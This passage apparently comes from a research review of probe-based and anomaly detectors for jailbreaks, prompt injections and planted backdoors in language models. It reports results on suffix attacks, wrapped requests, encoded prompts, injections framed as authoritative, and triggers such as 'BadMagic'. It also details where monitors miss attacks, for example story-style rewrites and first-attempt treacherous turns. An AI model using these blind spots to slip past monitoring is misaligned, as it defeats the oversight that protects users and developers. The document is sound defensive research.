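SAA on Llama 2 almost exactly matches the first family in the invented example. Its prompts score higher than most benign ones but cluster near the threshold. MTK caught 11 per cent of them at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4 per cent. If the attack and benign scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 would correspond to detection of about 72 per cent at that rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the threshold until the false-positive rate reached 7.6 per cent, MTK caught all of the SAA prompts. A different sample of calibration prompts could easily change the false-positive rate by that much, so neither 11 per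 cent nor 100 per cent is a stable measure of the detector. The miss on Llama 3 was more consistent.

The SAA prompts supplied with MTK all contain the same harmful request, so this result might have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore put 850 different requests into the SAA templates. MTK caught 11 per cent of them on Llama 2, under 1 per cent on Llama 3 and 2 per cent on Vicuna. Without the suffixes, it caught 94 per cent on Llama 2 and 97 per cent on Llama 3, but only 7 per cent on Vicuna. This suffix therefore kept the prompts under the threshold, at least on the Llama models.

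The problem extends beyond MTK. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20 per cent. Without SAA, nine combinations still had such a family, usually the Zulu translations.

Windowed perplexity had an average AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60, but on three of the four models it caught every SAA prompt at a threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms. Someone who chose detectors by average AUROC would discard the only method that reliably caught this attack.

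### Swapping the reference prompts

MTK's score for a prompt depends partly on its 1,600 reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues drew new sets of references while keeping the test prompts and the random choices in MTK's final stage fixed. On Mistral, detection of the same SAA prompts ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. They also reran the whole released procedure with 50 different random seeds, and the default seeds in MTK's code ranked first or second by average AUROC on every model. They draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose those seeds, but a user who draws new references should expect somewhat worse results.

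They also tested a deliberate change. They replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts in the style of SAA, none of which appeared in the test, and recalibrated the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, then the average for the other eleven families:

| References replaced | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
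|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4%, 61% | 0.2%, 79% | 44%, 47% | 1%, 56% |
| With ordinary harmful requests | 0%, 56% | 0.2%, 79% | 36%, 42% | 1%, 56% |
| With SAA-style prompts | 71%, 56% | 100%, 73% | 32%, 10% | 100%, 49% |

Adding examples of a known attack closed the detection gap on three models but somewhat reduced detection of the other attack families. On Mistral it made everything worse, and average detection of the other eleven families fell from 47 to 10 per cent. A developer who patches a detector after each new attack therefore needs to retest it on all the earlier attacks.

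### Recognising a new source of attacks

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use calibration data for a different purpose. Their method, Persist-3, takes a stream of attack prompts and tests whether they come from a method that the defender already knows. It starts with a distance: how far the new prompt's activations lie from those of each known attack method, using a squared Mahalanobis distance in at most 32 dimensions. It then converts each distance into a conformal *p*-value:

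*p* = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (*n* + 1)

The *n* calibration prompts come from the known method. If there are 99 of them and four lie at least as far away as the new prompt, *p* = 5/100 = 0.05. A low *p* means that the prompt fits the known method poorly. For each known method, Persist-3 averages −log *p* over the last ten prompts. It then takes the smallest average, which belongs to the best-fitting method, and raises an alarm if this value stays at or above a threshold for three steps in a row.

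For a new prompt from the known method, the chance that the *p*-value is at most 0.05 is at most 5 per cent, whatever the shape of the distribution. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new prompt with any calibration prompt would not change the probabilities. That assumption fails when an attacker alters a known method.

To bound the chance of a false alarm at any given step for the alarm as a whole, Qian and colleagues also assume that the prompts are independent and that the attacker uses one method for at least 12 prompts. With 99 calibration prompts, the bound is about 36 per cent if the threshold is 1 unit above the average evidence under the known method, and 1.6 per cent if it is 2 units above. They choose the threshold from validation streams, so the bound does not guarantee any particular alarm rate in advance.

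A "false alarm" here is a known attack that the method mistakes for a new one. The stream contains only attacks, so the test does not measure how often Persist-3 would flag ordinary users.

On four models, Qian and colleagues left out each of eleven attack methods in turn and built streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the unseen method halfway. Persist-3 detected the switch in 46 per cent of these streams. It raised no false alarms in 1,835 streams from a single known method, and raised them in 0.6 per cent of streams that switched between two known methods. SR-DKW, an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 65 per cent of the unseen methods with no more false alarms. The theory and results both show that an unseen method is hard to detect when it resembles even one known method.

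In a replay of recorded streams containing 1,729 attacks that had originally succeeded against Llama 2, MTK alone blocked 40 per cent of those attacks. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47 per cent and adding SR-DKW raised it to 50 per cent, assuming that sending a prompt for stricter review prevents the harm. These gains are modest, but unlike most published scores, they were measured on successful jailbreaks.

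The method is suited to detecting an attacker who sends many similar prompts. Even at its fastest, Persist-3 needs 12 prompts from a new source before its decision depends on that source alone, so it offers little protection against a treacherous turn that succeeds on the first attempt.

### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic have both built probes for production use, with published false-positive rates much lower than 5 per cent. But these probes are trained on labelled examples, and each covers a particular kind of misuse.

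Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's probes for requests to help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on labelled attacks and harmless prompts, then chose the threshold that minimised

(50 × false-positive rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

These weights apply to rates, so they don't make each false alarm ten times worse than each miss. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would mean 9,990 false alarms per million prompts. That would count the same in the formula as missing 10 per cent of the attacks, or 100. Each missed attack would therefore count about 100 times as much as each false alarm.

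Kramár and colleagues also report results with the weight on missed attacks reduced from 5 to 1. The table shows both versions of the probe they selected for further tests:

| Test prompts | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Coding requests in very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Questions about computer security | 6.7% | 2.0% |
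| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Short, plain requests | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Requests hidden in very long prompts | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Conversations that turn malicious gradually | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 69.6% |

The coding requests come from samples of real user traffic with personal information removed, so these figures were measured on a test set, not on the live service. They still show that a single false-positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of request. At the first threshold, a legitimate security question was nearly ten times as likely to trigger an alarm as an ordinary coding request.

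Other probe designs failed most on very long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its scores over every token missed 99 per cent of the attacks in long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the harmful part. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught all of these attacks but flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

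*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A trained linear probe reads every layer of the model throughout an exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers tested it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, running it beside the live service without affecting it.

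The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. In a million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The probe raised alarms about as often as the 5 per cent detector in the worked example. This rate is tolerable because a false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time and does not interrupt the user. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1 per cent to the computing required.

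The 0.05 per cent includes any correct refusals, so it's a refusal rate, not strictly a false-positive rate. It is lower than the 0.38 per cent rise in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for the first version, on 5,000 conversations. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested their own implementation of the older design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic. They had set its threshold for 0.1 per cent refusals on WildChat, a set of public conversations with real users, so in this case the threshold produced fewer refusals in production than its target. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

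To test detection, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and none that worked on all eight. This tests the system against people who adapt to it, whereas most detector papers use fixed sets of published jailbreaks.

Neither company's result shows that an anomaly detector could achieve such low false-alarm rates. Both teams trained their probes on labelled attacks, which the builder of an anomaly detector doesn't have, and Kramár and colleagues also used attacks to choose the threshold. Anthropic's second stage works because a classifier can recognise weapons advice by reading the exchange. If a model's harmful action looks harmless in the text, a second classifier reading the same text can't dismiss the false alarms without also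 dismissing the real one.

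## What the detectors respond to: wording, topic, harm or a changed mechanism

A detection rate shows how well a detector separates two sets of prompts, but not which difference it relies on. Suppose the trusted set is mostly recipes and homework questions, and someone tells a chatbot to play a pirate and explain how to break into a neighbour's house. If the chatbot complies, a detector might raise an alarm because the prompt reads like a pirate story, because the trusted set contains nothing about locks, because burglary is harmful, or because the model answered through a process it doesn't normally use. Only the last reason supports a claim about unusual reasoning.

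### Controls that separate the explanations

An experimenter can separate the four with pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, such as opening a neighbour's lock and replacing one's own. The experimenter writes each request plainly and again inside the same jailbreak wording ("wrapped"), runs all four versions through the model, and records whether it answers or refuses. The table gives the score that each explanation predicts:

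| Request | Model | Odd wording | Unfamiliar topic | Harm | Changed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, plain | answers | low | low | low | low |
| Harmless, about locks, plain | answers | low | high | low | low |
| Harmless, about locks, plain | refuses | low | high | low | unclear |
| Harmless, about locks, wrapped | answers | high | high | low | low |
| Harmless, about locks, wrapped | refuses | high | high | low | unclear |
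| Harmful, about locks, plain | refuses | low | high | high | low |
| Harmful, about locks, plain | answers | low | high | high | unclear |
| Harmful, about locks, wrapped | refuses | high | high | high | low |
| Harmful, about locks, wrapped | answers | high | high | high | high |

The last column assumes the trusted set includes some refusals on other topics. Without them, an ordinary refusal would involve a mechanism that the trusted set lacks. The unclear cells cover ordinary lapses of training, which may or may not count as a changed mechanism.

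Many published tests compare successful or attempted jailbreaks (the last row) with everyday prompts (the first row). All four explanations predict high scores for the jailbreaks and low scores for the everyday prompts, so a good result can't distinguish them. The most important comparison is between wrapped harmful requests that the model refuses and those it answers. However, a detector could pass this test just by registering that the model is about to answer. The harmless rows rule that out, because the model answers nearly every harmless request and such a detector would give those high scores too.

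A detector that reads only the prompt can't be tested on the same prompt as both a successful and a failed jailbreak. If random sampling leads a model to answer a prompt once and refuse it once, the activations at the end of the prompt are identical both times. The successes and failures therefore have to be different prompts, which may differ in wording or severity as well as in outcome.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, show why a test should disguise harmful and benign prompts in the same way. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, in Base64 or one of two letter ciphers, an internal harmfulness score separated them from plain benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple measure of character variety, computed without a model, reached at least 0.997. When they encoded both kinds of prompt, the internal score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and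 0.52.

Farzam and colleagues, who built FrameShield, found that information about a prompt's goal and information about its framing peak at different layers. A builder's choice of layer may therefore partly determine which explanation fits.

The harmfulness of a request and the model's behaviour also need separate labels. When Zhao and colleagues removed the fixed formatting that normally follows a user's request, a Llama 3 model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96 to 59 per cent, although the requests' wording and harmfulness had not changed.

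### Probes that learned their datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn wording. They trained classifiers on the last token's activations in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one benign dataset and one malicious dataset for each classifier. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

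They then tested the classifiers on datasets that they had not used in training. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The ranges cover the seven models:

| Test prompts | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Same datasets, classified correctly | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
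| HarmBench (harmful), flagged | 10.5–30.5% | 0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful), flagged | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |
| Dolly (harmless), flagged | 12.4–20.8% | 4.8–11.0% |

With ForbiddenQuestions as the malicious training set, the classifiers for six of the seven models flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts, so a badly placed threshold can't fully explain the low detection rates. Grammar may be part of the cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while much of Alpaca, like most of HarmBench and AdvBench, consists of commands. A classifier could therefore do well in training by treating questions as malicious.

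To test how well wording alone separates the datasets, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from each word or short phrase in a prompt and ignores everything else. Its accuracy on the original datasets ranged from 84 to 100 per cent and was mostly above 95. This shows that wording is enough to separate them, although the probes might have used something else.

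Their next experiment tested the probes more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8 to 37 per cent of these harmless rewrites as benign. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites to change their structure, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. Plain harmless requests therefore got high scores when they shared the sentence patterns of harmful ones, as the wording explanation predicts and the harm explanation doesn't.

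The rewrites are imperfect controls. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some rewrites may therefore have read strangely, and paraphrasing would have removed that strangeness along with the sentence pattern.

The probes also responded to individual words. They raised false alarms on 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

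Two further checks make it unlikely that the high scores come from a changed mechanism. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were 94 to 98 per cent accurate on the training datasets. Probes on base models, which have no trained refusal to override, reached more than 99 per cent.

The training data limit how far these results extend. When a classifier is trained on one benign and one malicious dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each, nothing in the training favours harm over any other difference between them. The classifier's failure doesn't show that activations lack information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time.

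### More varied training data and a classification instruction

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on a much wider mixture, drawn from 13 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and ordinary chat. They left out one dataset at a time and tested the probe on it. Nine of the datasets contained malicious prompts, which the probe had to rank above a shared pool of benign ones.

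They also tried to make the activations easier to read. After the user's message they added a short instruction telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of this suffix. The system then restored the state it had saved before the suffix, so the user's reply was unaffected. Another version of the suffix used the meaningless labels A and B. The averages over the nine datasets were:

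| Model | AUROC: no suffix | AUROC: A/B | AUROC: malicious/benign | Detected at 1% false alarms: no suffix | Same: A/B | Same: malicious/benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 18% | 35% | 42% |

Even without a suffix, the probes ranked unfamiliar attacks fairly well, with an AUROC of at least 0.80 on every dataset. *False Sense of Security*, by contrast, reported near-zero detection. The probes' more varied training data probably account for some of the difference. The choice of metric may account for more, since the probes still missed most attacks on average at a threshold that allows 1 per cent false alarms. On one set of prompt injections, the Llama probe without a suffix caught only 6 per cent despite its AUROC of 0.80.

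The malicious/benign suffix raised AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama and Gemma, the A/B version's AUROC differed from that of the malicious/benign suffix by less than one point on average. An unrelated sentence about the ocean made no difference on Llama but helped a little on Gemma. David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify improves the ranking, whatever the labels mean. Meaningful labels still helped at the strict threshold, especially on Llama, where the A/B suffix made detection worse than with no suffix.

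David and Fomin present the A/B result as a partial answer to the worry about trigger words, since the suffix helps even when it contains no vocabulary about attacks. This addresses the worry only for the suffix, because the user's prompt still contains alarming words that the probe may depend on. The shared benign pool also lacks a harmless request matched to each attack in topic and style. David and Fomin accept this limit and don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness.

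A simple way to check whether a probe responds to something other than harm is to test how well it separates two collections of harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* with a linear probe trained to detect harm at an early layer. The probe separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from benign prompts within the same benchmark with an AUROC of only 0.643. They call it "substantially a topic detector", although collections can also differ in style and format, so wording may have contributed. An anomaly detector seems even more exposed to this problem, because its training includes no information about which differences from the trusted set are harmless.

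### Harmful requests that succeed

Luo and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the full control design. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench and wrote each one both plainly and inside a jailbreak wrapper, using the same five families of wrapper for the harmful and benign requests. They ran the prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, and another model judged whether each reply was harmful.

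Their main score comes from the model's attention heads. They inserted a short trained marker near the start of the prompt, measured the attention from the last token to the marker, and passed the result to a classifier trained on harmful and safe requests. A wrapper could not move the marker, so they had a fixed place to measure. They removed the marker when generating replies.

Let μ₁₁ be the average score for wrapped harmful requests, μ₁₀ for plain harmful ones, μ₀₁ for wrapped benign ones and μ₀₀ for plain benign ones. Three quantities summarise the scores:

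- effect of harm: ½[(μ₁₀ − μ₀₀) + (μ₁₁ − μ₀₁)] = 0.521
- effect of wrapping: ½[(μ₀₁ − μ₀₀) + (μ₁₁ − μ₁₀)] = −0.094
- interaction: μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ − μ₀₁ + μ₀₀ = −0.257

Solving these shows that harm raised the score by about 0.65 in plain prompts and 0.39 in wrapped ones. Wrapping raised the score of benign requests by about 0.03 and lowered that of harmful requests by about 0.22. The detector mainly responded to harm, and jailbreak wording weakened that response. A detector of odd wording would have scored both kinds of request higher when they were wrapped. With wrapping, the AUROC for harmful against benign requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803, while the number of harmful requests that Llama answered rose from 5 to 27.

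Comparing jailbreaks that succeeded with those that failed helps distinguish a response to harm from a response to a changed mechanism. Of the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, 27 succeeded and 73 failed. If the score tracks whatever makes a jailbreak work, the successes should score higher than the failures. They usually scored lower, with an AUROC of 0.220. At a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms, the detector would have blocked 31 of the failures and only 4 of the successes.

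The plain harmful requests showed the same reversal, with an AUROC of 0.128, though only five of them succeeded. The wrappers therefore can't be the only cause. Perhaps the model is more likely to answer a harmful request when its activations represent the harm only weakly. A detector that relies on the same signal would then miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse.

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models, seven stronger attacks and a second judge. Including the main result, the confidence interval for AUROC was entirely below 0.5 in 12 of the 23 combinations and entirely above 0.5 in none. The combinations are far from independent because they reuse the same requests.

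The measured activity contained information about success, since a classifier trained on outcomes instead of harm separated wrapped successes from wrapped failures with an AUROC of 0.930. This fell to 0.875 on wrapper families left out of training and to 0.725 on another collection of jailbreaks, which fits the poor transfer that Kirch and colleagues found for predictors of success. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports similar separation before the first word of the reply, with AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976 for a linear probe on 300 examples. These examples came from only 50 requests, each run in six states, so some of the signal may reflect which requests the model tends to answer.

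Both results compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, so neither establishes a changed mechanism. The classifiers may only be detecting that the model is about to comply. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to show that the classifiers give low scores to harmless requests that the model answers.

### Prompt injections that succeed and fail

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) includes that comparison for prompt injections. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 injections and 1,000 benign controls on each of two models, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma. Every prompt consisted of a trusted task followed by external content, such as a support ticket to summarise. An attack counted as successful only if another language model judged that the reply materially followed the injected instruction. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

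They adapted five methods to this layout:

- PIShield is a linear probe on the prompt's last token, trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones.
- J-Lens translates activations into words that the model is disposed to say. A classifier then looks for words linked to attacks, such as "fake" and "injection". It also reads the first 20 tokens of the reply, so it can't act entirely in advance.
- Attention Tracker measures whether attention has moved from the trusted task to the external content.
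- The role-confusion method measures how far the model represents the external content as if it were a system message, the kind that carries an application designer's instructions.
- The exposure probe, developed by Dong and colleagues, learns from records of AI agents whether the latest result from a tool contained an injection.

For each attention head it uses, Attention Tracker computes

focus = *A*(trusted) / [*A*(trusted) + *A*(untrusted)]

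where *A* is the attention that the last token gives to each part of the prompt. The detector's score is 1 minus the average focus. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the task and 0.1 to the external content, its focus is 0.75 and it contributes a score of 0.25. If an injection reverses the two amounts, the contribution rises to 0.75.

The table gives AUROC against the same benign controls, separately for successful and failed attacks:

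| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, while the other three methods detected successful attacks better. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-Lens pick up the model's recognition of an attack, which may be strongest when the injection is blatant and the model rejects it. The other three signals seem closer to the attack's influence on the reply. The model also responded normally to the benign controls, so a high score from these methods can't simply mean that the model is about to comply.

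An overall AUROC hides the difference between a detector's performance on successful and failed attacks, because it averages the AUROCs for the two groups, weighted by the number of attacks in each. On Gemma, where 72 per cent of the attacks failed, PIShield had the best overall AUROC, 0.935. Attention Tracker was the best at detecting the attacks that worked, although its overall AUROC was only 0.707.

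A method's training labels don't determine which kind of attack it detects better. Like PIShield, the exposure probe was trained only to detect whether an injection was present, yet it detected successful attacks better than unsuccessful ones. The gap was 0.061 on Qwen and 0.239 on Gemma.

Part of that difference may come from wording. To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with versions that worked, in which text around the external content presented the injected instruction as authoritative. These versions made up 41 per cent of the successes on Gemma (234 of 569) but only 7 per cent on Qwen (53 of 800). A detector that responded to the added text would therefore seem better at detecting success than it was, particularly on Gemma. Attention Tracker's gap was about 0.25 on both models, so the added text probably doesn't explain most of its result. Successful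 and failed attacks could still differ in length, source or type, and Gupta and Tembey call for tests with matched attacks and direct interventions on the model.

Gupta and Tembey also cite BASIS, a system with separate probes for whether an injection is present and whether it succeeds. The presence probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on six models, but it was much worse at predicting which injections would succeed. Its AUROC on that task was 0.707, compared with 0.953 for a probe trained on outcomes.

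Outcome labels would not be available for a treacherous turn that nobody has seen. The role-confusion method comes closest to working without them, because its probes were trained on 700 web documents presented under different roles, none of them attacks. It still reached AUROCs of 0.822 and 0.802 on successful injections. But the method depends on knowing beforehand that external content gains influence when the model treats it like a system message, and an anomaly detector is supposed to work without that kind of knowledge.

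## The same detectors on planted backdoors and on adversarial inputs

A detector that responds to unusual reasoning in general should do about as well on a planted backdoor as on an input that makes an unmodified model go wrong. Running one method on both would check this if little else differed between the two tests. In practice, the model and the data also differ, the scoring method often does, and sometimes one network reads text while the other reads images.

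### Quirky models and altered images

EleutherAI's quirky models contain a mild backdoor: a name in the prompt switches the model from correct answers to an unreliable rule. For its later tests, EleutherAI fine-tuned Mistral 7B on twelve sets of questions and dropped two on which the model didn't learn the quirk well enough. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, each with one of four names that, like "Alice", call for correct answers. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve new names for each of the two behaviors, so a detector had to handle harder questions and unfamiliar names at the same time.

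The best online detector was Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average, with an average AUROC of 0.87. The best offline detector, quantum entropy, averaged 0.94. It rescales the test batch so that trusted inputs would vary equally in every direction, then looks for a direction in which the batch varies much more than trusted inputs would. Such a direction suggests that the batch contains a group of inputs that the trusted set lacks, so the detector gives extra weight to distance along it. The quirky test suits this method because the batch contained many Bob-like prompts and the model answered them all by the same rule.

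Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.87 across the ten tasks but scored at least 0.988 on seven of them, so its average on the other three was only about 0.58. Those three were answering science questions, judging the sentiment of a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The science questions were an especially awkward test because the correct answer was "true" for over 95 per cent of the easy ones and "false" for over 95 per cent of the hard ones.

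Mahalanobis distance did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.87) as on those where they would differ (0.86), so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. It may have been detecting how the model classifies names. A quirky model has to classify the name it reads before it can choose a rule, and that classification is probably visible in its activations. A model that succumbs to an ordinary jailbreak hasn't been deliberately trained to switch rules in this way.

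EleutherAI then tried the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to make a classifier mislabel them. On a standard image classifier, the detector's AUROC was around 0.8, depending on the layer. On a robust classifier, built to resist such changes, it did no better than chance. An alternative detector, which estimates how much the output would change if parts of the activations were replaced, did slightly better than chance on the robust classifier.

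The scores of 0.87 and 0.8 show that distance from normal activations can detect both planted and unplanted failures. They can't show which kind is easier to detect, because one is an average over ten text tasks and the other comes from an exploratory experiment on images.

The detectors may have failed on the robust classifier for at least two reasons. First, most of the altered images may not have fooled the classifier. It would then have processed them normally, and chance would be the right score, as with a jailbreak attempt that the model refuses. Second, an image that does fool a robust classifier may have to imitate the features the classifier normally uses, which would make its activations look ordinary. Developers now train chatbots to resist known attacks, so if the second explanation is right, jailbreaks that still work on those chatbots may also be hard to detect.

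### The drop on Llama 3.1

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B aside to check its methods on a second model. In a follow-up, EleutherAI reported that detection stayed good on Llama's arithmetic tasks but was poor on all the others. Johnston and colleagues give the AUROC for each task. The averages below are over the online detectors they tried:

| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Llama, best detector | Llama learned the quirk |
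|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 | yes |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.58 | yes |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.74 | yes |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.56 | no |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.58 | no |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.57 | no |

Three of the low scores on Llama are weak evidence about the detectors, because the model hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently on hard questions. The detectors' real failures were on the population and sentiment tasks. In the population task, the correct answer was accidentally always "true" for the easy Alice-like questions and never "true" for the hard ones. This flaw alone can't explain the result on Llama, because the detectors averaged 0.91 on Mistral with the same flaw.

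EleutherAI found a better explanation in how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie in the model's activations. At each layer it computed

*S* = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where each μ is the average of the activations for one kind of prompt, and the total variance adds up the variance of every activation over both kinds. If the two averages are 2 units apart and the total variance is 40, *S* is 4/40 = 0.1. If they are 0.6 apart, *S* is 0.009. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well where *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

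As expected, a detector based on distance fails when the two groups lie close together. More worryingly, separation in the activations was only weakly related to separation in the model's answers (*R*² = 0.09), so a model can answer quite differently in two situations while its activations stay close together. A builder also can't compute *S* in advance, because that requires examples of the anomaly.

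More elaborate detectors didn't help. EleutherAI tried a normalising flow, a network trained to reshape activations into a simple distribution, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. With their better scoring rules, both averaged 0.74 on Llama, the same as Mahalanobis distance. The autoencoder's results also correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with those of Mahalanobis distance, so the two methods did well and badly on the same tasks and layers.

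Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, though they think such methods may be useful where the stakes are low. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

The drop also makes comparisons between kinds of anomaly harder to trust. The average for quantum entropy fell from 0.94 on Mistral to 0.79 on Llama. For Mahalanobis distance it fell from 0.82 to 0.74 in the figures of Johnston and colleagues, who give a lower value for Mistral than EleutherAI's original 0.87. Changing the language model thus moved the average by at least as much as switching from quirky models to adversarial images. On prompt injections, the modified Mahalanobis baseline that Belrose and colleagues used averaged 0.89 over nine tasks but ranged from 0.57 to 1.00. In all these tests, the choice of task and model affected the scores more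 than whether somebody had planted the behaviour.

### Labelled classifiers for jailbreaks and backdoors

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, tested one procedure, which they call hidden state forensics, on jailbreaks and backdoors in the same four language models. It compares average activations on normal and abnormal prompts, picks the parts of the model where they differ most, and trains a small neural network to classify new prompts from the activations there. A lighter version uses only the number of activations above a threshold in each of those parts.

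Zhou and colleagues report an average accuracy of 98.54 per cent on jailbreaks and 94.73 per cent on backdoors. They trained a separate classifier for each attack on labelled examples, so neither result is about anomaly detection. They did not test whether a classifier trained on one kind of attack could recognise the other.

The four-point gap comes from a single model, Gemma 7B, so it doesn't mean that jailbreaks are easier to detect. Both averages match the lighter version, whose accuracy on Gemma was 99 per cent for jailbreaks and about 82 per cent for backdoors. Without Gemma, the averages are 98.4 per cent for jailbreaks and 98.8 per cent for backdoors. The full version, which uses the activations themselves, averaged over 99 per cent on both.

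With scores this high, the difference between the two datasets matters more than the difference between the scores:

- For jailbreaks, the normal prompts all came from Alpaca, and the attacks came from four other sources. A classifier could do well by learning to tell the collections apart, as Wang and colleagues found with their probes.
- For backdoors, the normal and triggered prompts came from the same collections, which is a better control. But the classifier trained on the very prompts that Zhou and colleagues had used to plant the backdoors, and a defender would rarely have the attacker's own training data. The two triggers were also fixed phrases, "BadMagic" and "Discussing OpenAI", which a classifier could learn to recognise as words.

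Zhou and colleagues also tested the lighter jailbreak classifier for Llama 2 on 200 jailbreaks made by a method that was not in its training data, and it caught 92 per cent of them. They tested the backdoor classifiers only on the two triggers used in training.

### Losses that rise and fall together

The functional attribution method of Keenan and colleagues needs no examples of anomalies and doesn't read activations. It takes the model's own output on a new input and measures the loss, which is low when the model gives that output a high probability. Computing the loss therefore doesn't require knowing the right answer.

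The method then changes the model's weights slightly, about a thousand times in a row. Each step combines a small move that improves performance on ordinary data, a pull back towards the original weights and some random noise. After every step it records the loss on the new input and on each trusted input. The score is the average correlation between the new input's series of losses and those of the *n* trusted inputs:

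score(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ corr(ℓ(*x*), ℓ(*z*ᵢ))

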